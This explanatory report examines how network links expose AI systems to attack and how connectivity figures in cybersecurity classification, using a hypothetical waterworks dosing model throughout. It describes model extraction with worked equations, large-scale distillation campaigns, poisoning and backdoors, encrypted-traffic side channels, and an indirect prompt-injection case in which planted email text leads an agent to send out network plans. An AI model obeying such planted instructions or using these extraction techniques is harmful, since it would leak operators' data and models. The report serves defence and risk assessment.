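# Network connectivity as an attack surface for AI systems, and its place in cybersecurity classification

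## What does it mean for an AI system to be connected, and what is being classified?

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines an AI system roughly as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Some AI systems run on a computer that exchanges nothing with the outside world. Others take in data, instructions and software over a network and send their results back the same way. A system's connectivity is the set of links it uses for this, whether wired or wireless, inside the organisation or beyond it. Operators add links to do things like collect readings from a distant site or make repairs without a site visit. But each link also adds to the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can put something into the system, take something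 out or observe it.

In a hypothetical waterworks, a small controller reads the water's flow, cloudiness and remaining chlorine, and a trained model on that controller sets how much chlorine a pump adds. Some industrial controllers already run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies or keeping a process in a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber defence agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Setting a chemical dose goes further because the model acts on the process directly. The agencies advise operators to limit such control where no human is in the loop.

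### What an attacker can reach

Stealing a technician's password or exploiting a flaw in the controller's operating system is an ordinary attack, which would work just as well if the controller held no AI. An AI-specific attack targets what the model learns, decides or reveals. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, trace the difference to the way these models get their rules, which a training procedure derives from data instead of a programmer writing them. The result is usually unreadable to humans, so nobody can be entirely sure from inspecting a model what it will do with an odd input. In practice the two kinds of attack mix, as when an intruder breaks into a server by ordinary means to tamper with the training data stored there.

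Both kinds threaten confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality fails when, for example, an attacker recovers patient records from a medical model. Availability fails when the system stops doing its job, as when a manipulated spam filter blocks legitimate mail. Integrity fails when the attacker gets the system to produce a particular wrong output, which is the main concern at a waterworks.

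The main AI-specific attacks are few enough to define here.

- Evasion alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers have altered stop signs so that a vision model takes them for speed limit signs.
- Poisoning corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns, or the material it looks up. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, a poisoned model reads traffic signs correctly until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, which it takes for a speed limit of 100. Ordinary test data would not reveal the fault.
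- Model extraction reconstructs a model, or part of it, from its answers to queries. (Copying the model file off a disk gets the thief the same thing, but that is ordinary theft.)
- Related privacy attacks use a model's answers to work out what was in its training data, or whether a given record was there at all.
- An energy-latency attack feeds a model inputs that make it slow and power-hungry, at the expense of everyone else who needs it.
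- Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The stakes rise with an AI agent, a system that acts through tools, because the agent can carry the instructions out.

These attacks enter through different parts of the system, and few systems have all the parts.

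| Part | What it is | At the waterworks | What an attacker who reaches it can attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Past sensor readings and the doses that operators chose | Poisoning |
| Model file | The trained parameters | A small file on the controller | Theft, or replacement with a doctored model |
| Query interface | Where inputs go in and answers come out | Sensor inputs and the dose signal | Evasion, model extraction, privacy and energy-latency attacks |
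| Retrieved documents | Material a language model looks up before it answers | None | Poisoning, indirect prompt injection |
| Tools | Programs or devices that an AI agent can operate | None; the model's only output is the dose | Harmful actions, by way of prompt injection |
| Updates | New versions of the model or its software | Files that a technician loads | Poisoning, or ordinary malicious code |
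| Logs | Records of inputs, outputs and user actions | Readings and doses, hour by hour | Spying, hiding an attack, or poisoning if the logs later serve as training data |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by what the attacker needs: control of some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, or merely the ability to send queries. An attacker can get these through a network link, but also through a dishonest employee or a tampered USB stick, so it takes some work to say which attacks depend on a connection.

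*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 recorded attacks, of which 53.6% exploited weaknesses in the model, 35.2% in the data and 11.2% in the deployment. The analysis sorts attacks by the layer where the weakness lay, so none of these figures, including the 11.2%, shows what share came over a network. An attacker can exploit a weakness in a model through a public web service or from a keyboard in the same room. The counts also leave out the many attacks that go unreported.

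An operator can at least find out what is connected to what. ETSI requires developers, operators and those who look after the data to keep an inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on and connect to one another.

### Forms of connectivity

*Classification Method and Key Measures* (2014), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives the most useful list of ways to connect an industrial system. It distinguishes five forms of connectivity and numbers them as levels. The list predates the current wave of AI, and ANSSI has since replaced the method, but the five forms still cover most of the connections an assessor meets. The waterworks can illustrate each form in order.

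At the start, the controller sits in a locked building with an air gap around it, meaning that no network link joins it to the outside. A technician brings updates on a USB stick and takes the logs away on a laptop. ANSSI calls the attack surface of such a system limited but not zero, since it still includes removable media, the maintenance staff's own machines, and insiders.

Head office then wants to see the dosing figures, so the company connects the controller to its internal network. Anyone who gets into the office computers may now be able to reach the plant. How easily they can do so depends largely on segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them. ANSSI's category applies whether or not the internal network is itself linked to the internet, so "internal" refers only to who runs the network, and outsiders may still be able to get in.

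Next the company replaces the cabled sensors with wireless ones. The model's inputs now travel by radio, and someone nearby can try to jam or interfere with them without touching a cable. ANSSI singles out attacks on the availability of wireless links as hard to guard against. Wireless arguably fits the sequence a little awkwardly, because it describes the medium of a link, while the other forms describe how far the link reaches. A plant could, for example, have radio sensors but no company network.

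The fourth form covers private links between sites and any arrangement that lets people operate the system from outside. If the controller's supplier has remote access for maintenance, its engineers can replace the model file from another city, and so can anyone who takes over their accounts. A line leased from a telecoms company still counts as private if the company reserves capacity on it for the plant and keeps other customers from interfering, though nobody can watch its whole length.

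Finally, the plant may send its data over a public network, such as the internet or the telephone system. ANSSI's typical example is water distribution, because reservoirs and pumping stations are scattered across a region. Attackers can easily reach several access points, and because the plant has no reserved capacity on the network, a surge in unrelated traffic can affect it.

The operator does not always choose how connected a system is. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and CISA tells buyers to ask whether the product can run on the premises or without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

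Exposure, or how easily attackers can reach a system, depends on the system's design as well as its connectivity. Two plants with identical internet links differ in exposure if one accepts commands over the link and the other only sends readings out.

### Connected and networked systems

Once the company joins the controller to its internal network, the waterworks has a connected AI system, meaning one AI system linked to a separate network. The later links change how far the connection reaches, but there is still only one AI system. If the company cut the link, the dosing model would still be complete and would keep working.

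A networked AI system is usually a network of nodes (devices, servers, vehicles or AI agents) that exchange data, model updates or instructions. The term also covers an AI system that runs a communications network, such as one that steers traffic between mobile phone masts.

The waterworks becomes part of a networked system when its owner enrols it, with thirty-nine other plants, in training a shared model through federated learning. Each plant trains the model on its own readings and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges all forty sets and returns a common model to every plant. Much of the appeal is that no plant hands over its raw data. But each plant now helps train the model that doses the water in the other thirty-nine towns. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks which poison a model directly, rather than its training data, are most prevalent in federated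 learning and in supply chains, where outsiders contribute parts of the model.

A system can be connected or networked without using the internet. The forty plants, for example, would still be networked if they exchanged their updates over leased private lines. The distinction can also depend on where an assessor draws the system's boundary. One plant assessed alone is a connected system with a link to a training server, while all forty plants and the server assessed together are a networked system. ANSSI's 2014 method lets the responsible organisation divide an installation into several systems and classify each separately, provided someone also analyses the risks of the whole.

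### Three meanings of "classification"

A system's "cybersecurity classification" can mean any of three things, and the waterworks example shows how much they can differ.

One is a class based on impact, the harm a successful attack would cause. ANSSI's *Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the successor to the 2014 method, uses four such classes, for impacts that would be low, moderate, high or catastrophic for the nation's population, economy and environment. The security measures mostly grow stricter from one class to the next. The assessor assumes the worst consequences of sabotage and ignores how likely they are. A mechanical stop that caps the chlorine pump's output could lower the class, because a hacker couldn't move it. A new internet link alone would not raise the class, because the same pump would still serve the same people.

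Another kind of rating includes exposure. Under the 2014 method, an assessor combined impact with likelihood, meaning how probable a successful attack seemed given the system's exposure, its users and the expected attackers. On such a scale, the waterworks' rating can rise as it gains links, even though nothing about the chlorine has changed. The method again assigned one of three cybersecurity classes. A class 3 system was not allowed any connection to a public network and needed authorisation before it went into service. The international industrial standard IEC 62443 instead sets its security levels by the type of attacker, from opportunists through criminals to states.

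The third meaning is a legal category, in which a law describes a group of products or operators and imposes duties on whoever falls within the description. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, covers products with digital elements whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network. Connectivity here helps determine whether the law applies more than how a product is rated, so the law may cover the connected controller but not the isolated one. An assessment can also acquire legal force. ANSSI, for example, drew up its 2014 classes to apply France's military programming law of December 2013.

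None of these is secrecy classification, which marks information as "secret" or "top secret" according to the damage its disclosure would do. The standard criteria in ANSSI's 2014 method are availability and integrity, not confidentiality, so a plant could be placed in the top class even if it held no secret documents.

They are also not the "high-risk" label in the EU's AI Act, which brings its own duties, including cybersecurity. That label depends mainly on what an AI system is for. The Act's listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, so the dosing model might well qualify, even in its locked building with no link to anything.

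## Which attacks on an AI model depend on a network?

A network link can let an attacker query an AI model, extract data from it, plant content that it will read, or change the data it learns from. Someone at the machine could often do the same, but a link also lets the attacker work from another country, automate a million attempts, and switch to a new name whenever the operator blocks the old one. Some attacks are feasible only with these advantages, though they hardly matter for others.

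### Searching for an input that fools the model

An attacker who doesn't know how a model works can still evade it by trial and error. Suppose a spam filter reports that a message is 97% likely to be spam. The sender changes a few words, sees the figure fall to 94%, keeps the change and tries another. If the filter reports only "spam" or "not spam", most changes have no visible effect, so the search takes far more queries, but it can still succeed.

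The search works only if the attacker can see the model's answers. Over a network, a program can send the inputs and read the answers without anyone watching. At the isolated waterworks, an attacker would have to repeatedly alter the sensor readings and observe the dose inside a locked building. An energy-latency attack requires less, because the attacker doesn't need to see the answers.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for an effective input on their own computer and send the target only the result. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives this as one motive for model extraction, along with avoiding the fees some services charge per query.

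### Extracting a small model exactly

Their simplest case is logistic regression, a basic kind of model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b))

The weights and the constant are the secret, and there are d + 1 of them. The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees p. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the conversion:

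ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The attacker can calculate the left side, so each query yields one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. d + 1 equations are enough to solve for them, provided that none follows from the others.

Suppose the waterworks had an alarm model with three inputs (flow, cloudiness and remaining chlorine), each measured as a departure from its normal value. With all three at zero, the model returns 0.119, whose log-odds are −2, so b is −2. Raising only flow by one unit gives 0.269, or log-odds of −1, so the weight on flow is 1. Raising only cloudiness by one unit gives 0.731, or log-odds of +1, so its weight is 3. Raising only chlorine by one unit gives 0.047, or log-odds of −3, so its weight is −1. After these four queries, the attacker can calculate the model's output for any reading without querying it again.

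Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained themselves to stand in for a victim's. They recovered the two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time. The amount of training data didn't affect the number of queries needed, so a model built on expensive data could still be copied with about a hundred. On Amazon's live service, their larger extraction took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. Neural networks were harder to copy because their equations aren't linear, but 11,125 queries were enough to copy a small one with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

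An obvious defence is to return only the label and withhold the probability. The attacker then has no equations to solve, but can still search for inputs where the label changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that this needed up to 100 times more queries. That increase is a serious obstacle for someone typing at a control panel, but much less of one for a program with a fast connection.

### Extracting one layer of a large model

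This kind of algebra doesn't work on large language models, because they have billions of parameters in many non-linear layers and accept only tokens (words or pieces of words), not arbitrary numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a partly successful attack that targets only the last layer.

To pick its next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. In one of Meta's LLaMA models, the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each full answer has 32,000 scores, but all answers are mixtures of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker who collects the answers to thousands of different prompts will find that, after the first 4,096, each new one is a combination of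 earlier ones. That number is the length of the list, known as the model's width. The attacker can also work out the layer's weights from the patterns, up to a change of coordinates that querying can't fully resolve.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned the full set of scores. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. By combining the two features, an attacker could recover the scores for the whole vocabulary, a few tokens at a time.

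With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also found the width of two versions of the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the last layer of these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo.

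OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper proposes, among other measures, forbidding customers from using both features in the same query, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Hiding the probabilities altogether would not have stopped the attack while customers could still favour tokens. It would only have taken more time and money, since the best method without probabilities needed about fifteen times as many queries per score as the best method with them.

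A layer of the kind stolen would account for only about 2% of the parameters in a LLaMA model with 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers below it.

Work from 2026 has partly explained and partly moved that barrier. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) used toy models to show that different weights below the last layer can produce identical outputs, in which case no number of queries can distinguish them. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix remained undetermined because the inputs that reached the matrix never exercised them.

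*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) went further, but on an easier target. Its attack uses queries alone to recover the effective parameters of a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times over. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues had listed several of a block's components, such as attention and normalisation, as beyond the reach of exact attacks. The new attack queries a single block directly. In a commercial model, a customer's input passes through other blocks on the way in and out, so the attack can't yet be used to steal a model through its public interface.

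Services still limit how many probabilities they return. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) gives 5 or 20 per token as typical limits and calculates how much this leaves unknown. If the 20 returned probabilities add up to 98%, for example, the attacker knows that the hidden ones add up to 2%. The paper measures separately how well skills are copied, because a copy can pick up a skill without closely matching the original's probabilities.

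### Copying what a model can do

*JudgeStealer* (2026) makes the same distinction between recovering a model's internal parts and imitating its behaviour. To imitate a model, the attacker collects its answers to many prompts and trains another model on them. Developers call this distillation and routinely do it with their own models. The attacker needs only ordinary answers, without probabilities or special settings. Imitation has become by far the more serious form of extraction.

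Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese AI companies had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These counts come from a company that wants the copying stopped, but the US government has made the same accusation. An advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names Alibaba and five other firms.

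A permanent connection also let the attackers in these campaigns test their methods and switch to newer models. One company sent Claude over twelve thousand requests, each testing a different way to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during another campaign, the company running that campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A stolen copy of the old model would not have given it access to the new one.

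In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described how operators had extracted protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, from the company's models without breaking encryption or compromising a database. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that hidden reasoning could be recovered from Anthropic's and Google's services too, also without a break-in.

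Defences have improved since. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that they reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99%. For a campaign the size of Alibaba's, a 90% reduction would leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as February's three campaigns combined, and a 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million.

### Getting training data out

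A model's answers can also reveal its training data. In the most limited attack, the attacker tries only to learn whether a given record was in the training set. Models tend to be more confident on their training examples, so the attacker submits the record and checks whether the answer is more confident than is normal for a new record of the same kind. The result is only probabilistic, but it can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set amounts to learning their diagnosis. With a network connection, the attacker can repeat the test for a whole list of people.

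Other attacks reconstruct the training data itself. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a face recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. Earlier researchers had shown how to reconstruct a recognisable face from it by searching for the image that the model matched most confidently to a given person's name. With language models, the attacker looks for prompts that make the model repeat its training text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) counts it as data extraction when any input makes a model produce text from a protected set, word for word or approximately, and assumes the attacker has access only to the public interface. Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, adds that attackers also try to extract the operator's prompts.

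All these attacks need the model's answers, so a link that carries data only inwards would stop them unless the attacker could read the answers some other way. If the machine has an outward link, an intruder who already controls it can copy out the whole model file without doing any of the algebra.

### How long a query attack takes

The time an attack takes is the number of queries it needs divided by the rate at which the service answers them. Reconstructing one face took about 20,600 queries, which is 24 minutes at the 70 milliseconds per query that Tramèr and colleagues use. If the operator limits every customer to 1,000 queries a day, one face takes almost 21 days, and all forty take more than two years.

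The attacker can shorten this time by making fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues first used 41,216 queries to extract a close copy of the face model, then reconstructed all forty faces from the copy without querying the original again. Under the same limit, those queries would take 41 days.

The attacker can also open more accounts. Using 42 accounts would reduce the 41 days to one. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 860 per account, so the average account would have stayed within the limit of 1,000. A limit per account therefore mostly determines how many accounts the attacker needs.

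Defenders therefore look for patterns across accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query in an extraction attack may look plausible, while signs of the attack build up over many queries. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. Because attackers spread their traffic over several providers, the agencies also recommend that companies share what they find. They further suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This kind of monitoring requires the operator to pool records of what all its customers ask, which Carlini and colleagues warn puts those customers' privacy at risk.

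Taking a model off the network protects it from query attacks roughly in proportion to how many queries they need, so very simple models gain the least. A person at the console of a disconnected machine, entering one query every ten seconds for eight hours a day, would need about 14 days for the 41,216 queries and would presumably attract attention. The four queries that solve the waterworks' alarm model would take forty seconds.

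### Planting content that a model will read

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without querying the model, by placing instructions in a document that the model fetches. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell these apart and to give the operator's instructions priority, but this training doesn't guarantee that a model will treat a sentence in a document as information rather than an order.

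Say the waterworks' head office uses an AI agent that reads incoming email, searches the company's files and sends messages. An outsider posing as a supplier emails the company and includes a passage telling the agent to forward the plant's network plans to an outside address. The agent reads the passage only when an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. If it takes the passage for an instruction, it can find the plans and send them. The attacker has no account with the company and has not broken into anything.

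The network delivers the attacker's text to the agent and carries away whatever the attacker wanted. It also makes the attack easy to repeat, since a single web page can reach every agent that opens it. If the agent runs on a well-known commercial model, the attacker can test the wording beforehand on their own account.

Blocking the agent's outgoing messages would prevent the theft in this example but not the injection. An agent that follows planted instructions can still delete files or change settings that it can access. A language model with no network link can also follow instructions planted in a document that someone brought in on a USB stick, though it then has no way to send information back to the attacker.

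### Changing what a model learns

Poisoning works through the data, so the attacker needs to reach only the data's source, not the model. How easy that is depends on where the data come from. Developers have more control over data they collect in-house, but Berghoff and colleagues thought in 2020 that the chance of targeted tampering might be very small even with publicly available data. That judgement looks less safe for today's general-purpose models, which usually learn from a large body of data from the open internet (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*). Anyone can publish there, though an attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect a particular page or that it will survive filtering.

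A live feed removes much of that uncertainty. If the waterworks retrains its dosing model every month on the latest logs, sent to the training server over the network, an attacker who can alter the logs in transit can inflate the recorded doses slightly. The next version of the model then learns to add a little too much chlorine. Its doses go into the following month's logs, where the attacker can inflate them again. Each month's data can still look similar to the previous month's. With a fixed data set, the attacker would have only one chance, and a change large enough to matter would be easier to spot.

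A few deliberate labeling errors may also go unnoticed among accidental ones. Berghoff and colleagues cite findings that as many as 30% of the labels in a data set can be wrong by accident. AVID, a public taxonomy of AI vulnerabilities that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, has a separate entry for "ingest poisoning." In federated learning, an attacker can send in a doctored model update instead of tampering with the data.

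Cutting the network connection stops further poisoning from outside, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The operator would have to retrain the model on data from before the attack, which requires knowing when the attack began.

### Attacks that work without a link

A camera or sensor is an input that attackers can still reach after the operator unplugs the network cable. Someone can alter a stop sign without any connection to the car that drives past it. Someone who clouds the water just upstream of the waterworks' sensor can change the dose even though the model is working correctly, because the sensor reading misrepresents the supply.

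An attacker needs information about the model to design an object that reliably fools a camera, so a connection can matter indirectly. But if the manufacturer sells the same model to everyone, the attacker can buy a copy, query it at home for as long as necessary, and bring the finished object to the isolated machine. Disconnecting that machine does not stop the attacker from querying other copies of the model.

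A backdoor planted before delivery doesn't need a network connection either. Berghoff and colleagues warn that developers often start from a pre-trained network or use software frameworks written by others, and that either may contain a backdoor. In their stop sign example, a yellow note seen through the camera triggers the backdoor. The attacker may well have used the internet to tamper with the model at the supplier, but isolating the system that uses the model after delivery is too late to prevent that.

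Removable media can carry attacks across an air gap. The technician's USB stick can bring in ordinary malicious code, a doctored model file or poisoned training data, and the laptop that collects the logs can take data out. If the same stick goes back and forth between the plant and an office computer, it works like a very slow network link, with one exchange per visit. That is too slow for attacks that need thousands of answers from the model, but one trip is enough to deliver a doctored file.

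| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Direction of data flow | Does disconnection stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model extraction | Many queries, with answers | In and out | Mostly; very simple models remain open to anyone at the console |
| Query-based evasion | Many queries, with answers | In and out | It stops the search, but not an input that the attacker prepared on another copy |
| Inference about training data | Queries, with answers | In and out | Mostly; people with local access can still try |
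| Energy-latency attack | Sending inputs | In | Yes, for remote attackers |
| Indirect prompt injection | Placing text in content the model reads | In, and also out if the aim is theft | Only partly; files carried in by hand can contain the text |
| Poisoning through live or web data | Influence over a data source | In | It stops further poisoning, but earlier damage remains |
| Backdoor planted before delivery | Access to the supplier's data, model or software | In, before delivery | No |
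| Physical object that fools a sensor | Presence near the sensor | In, through the sensor | No |
| Infected removable media | Contact with a device that someone will plug in | In, and out if the device returns | No |

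## What can an attacker do from the link itself, and does wireless make it worse?

An attacker who can't break into either end of a connection may still be able to attack the traffic between them. Traffic between an AI system and its users or sensors passes through switches, Wi-Fi routers and internet providers' equipment, and whoever controls any of these can read, alter, delay or block it. Encryption hides the contents and authentication exposes alterations, but neither stops an attacker from delaying or blocking messages.

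Listening to an unprotected link can be enough to steal a simple model. If the waterworks' sensor readings and the alarm model's probabilities travel over the same unencrypted cable, an eavesdropper sees the model's inputs and outputs together, and four sufficiently varied sets of readings are enough to solve for its weights. Limits on queries don't prevent this, because the eavesdropper never sends one.

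### What encryption leaves visible

Most AI services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS scrambles the content of each message but barely changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Encryption also doesn't hide when each message is sent. This matters for chatbots because they usually stream their answers, often sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If each packet has a constant 100 bytes of overhead, packets of 103, 111 and 105 bytes reveal tokens of 3, 11 and 5 characters. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used a language model to guess sentences from sequences of token lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

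In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell that a user was asking about a chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to identify the topic using only the size and timing of the encrypted replies. They kept a fifth of the versions out of the training data so that a classifier couldn't succeed only by recognising questions it had been trained on.

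Their score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. In the paper's results table, the best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models, although the text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models. For most models, packet sizes revealed more about the topic than timing did.

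A real eavesdropper would probably be looking for something rare, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one relevant conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms. The projection is based on little data. For four of these models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the conversations, and a single false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would explain the drop. A test of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, and at that rate only about one flagged conversation in six would be relevant. The researchers advise reading the projections conservatively, though they also found that more training data made the attack stronger.

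Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, lists three possible observers: a state actor at the internet provider, someone on the local network, or someone on the same Wi-Fi router. The main danger it describes is governments looking for people who ask about protests or banned material.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft also adopted, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the reply, so that the packet's size no longer reveals the token's length. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft still considers the remaining risk no longer practical. This is plausible because finding a rare topic takes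 a nearly perfect classifier.

Other fixes are incomplete or add overhead. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but the score for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini stayed at 94.8%. Injecting fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals protects best but slows replies and wastes bandwidth. A water sensor that sends a reading of the same length every ten seconds already works this way, so an eavesdropper learns almost nothing from its encrypted traffic.

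Later work has extended the attack to other targets. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten self-hosted open models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the replies, it also distinguished six kinds of request, such as summarising and writing code, with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction, were the most useful feature for identifying the model. Because bursts reflect both size and timing, a defence that hides only one leaves much of the pattern intact.

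The same researchers recorded teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of task. An eavesdropper who saw the traffic of just one agent could identify the task with 66.5% accuracy if the agents talked to each other directly, and 78% if they went through a coordinator. These figures probably overstate what a real eavesdropper could do, because this one had a complete list of the possible tasks and labelled examples of each. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on one way of organising the team and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

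Techniques that speed up a model can leak information too. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the guesses that prove right, so predictable passages arrive faster. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an eavesdropper used such patterns to tell which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy fell to 24% for one version of the technique, still far above the 2% expected from guessing.

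### Tampering on the way to the model

If the sensor readings travel unprotected, an attacker on the network path can lower the chlorine figure, and the dosing model will add more chlorine. This takes no knowledge of AI. But an attacker who also sees the resulting dose can search by trial and error for small, plausible changes to several readings that together change the dose greatly.

An attacker on the path could also replace a model file in transit from the supplier, or the update that one of the forty plants sends to the shared training server. A doctored model continues to have an effect after the attacker has left, whereas false readings affect the dose only while the attacker keeps sending them.

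Authentication makes such changes detectable. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. A digital signature works similarly but uses two keys. The supplier signs each model file with a private key, and every controller checks the signature with a public one, so an attacker who steals a controller still can't sign files. The check also catches a file swapped on a USB stick. The receiver also needs to check a counter or time stamp to stop an attacker from resending yesterday's readings or an old, faulty version of the model.

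A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may have been harmful from the start. This is a problem for open radio access networks (O-RAN), a design for mobile networks in which apps from different suppliers help control the radio equipment. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, describe strong entry checks. Apps come in signed packages, and the app and the controller must each prove their identity before exchanging data over TLS. But a signed app can still contain malicious code, or an operator can mistakenly let it change data it only needs to read. Most controllers don't monitor how an app behaves after approval.

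Gajjar and colleagues tested what an attacker with that kind of access could do to a model that detects interference from images of the radio spectrum. The attacker observed the model's inputs and outputs, trained a copy, and used the copy to calculate one fixed pattern to add to every image. The model was right 99.4% of the time with the faintest pattern but only 37.3% of the time with the strongest, which is worse than random guessing. On a working 4G/5G testbed, the model failed to detect a jammer's interference, so the network didn't adapt, errors rose and speeds fell. The attacker altered data inside the controller, so encrypting the radio links would not have prevented the attack.

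Authentication also doesn't stop an attacker from blocking or delaying messages. If the attacker blocks the readings, the waterworks' controller has to hold the last dose, stop the pump or switch to a preset dose, and that choice largely determines how much harm the attacker can do. Delay is harder to notice than blocking. A genuine reading that arrives ten minutes late makes the model dose for water that has already flowed past, unless the controller checks the time stamp.

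In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement implies that links relying on the affected cryptography need to move soon to the newer post-quantum standards, which don't share these weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have withheld their methods, so the statement does not imply that attackers can now read or forge encrypted traffic at will.

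### What radio range adds

An attacker has to reach the cable or take over a machine on the network to intercept wired traffic. With a wireless link, parking outside the fence may be enough, and a directional antenna lets the attacker intercept traffic from farther away. The attacker can then record the sizes and timing of encrypted messages without touching any of the plant's equipment.

The attacker can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open space, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 20 metres from the controller's antenna can match the received signal of a sensor 200 metres away with a hundredth of the sensor's transmitting power. Product requirements, including the cybersecurity requirements now in the EU's rules for radio equipment, cannot stop someone from transmitting noise.

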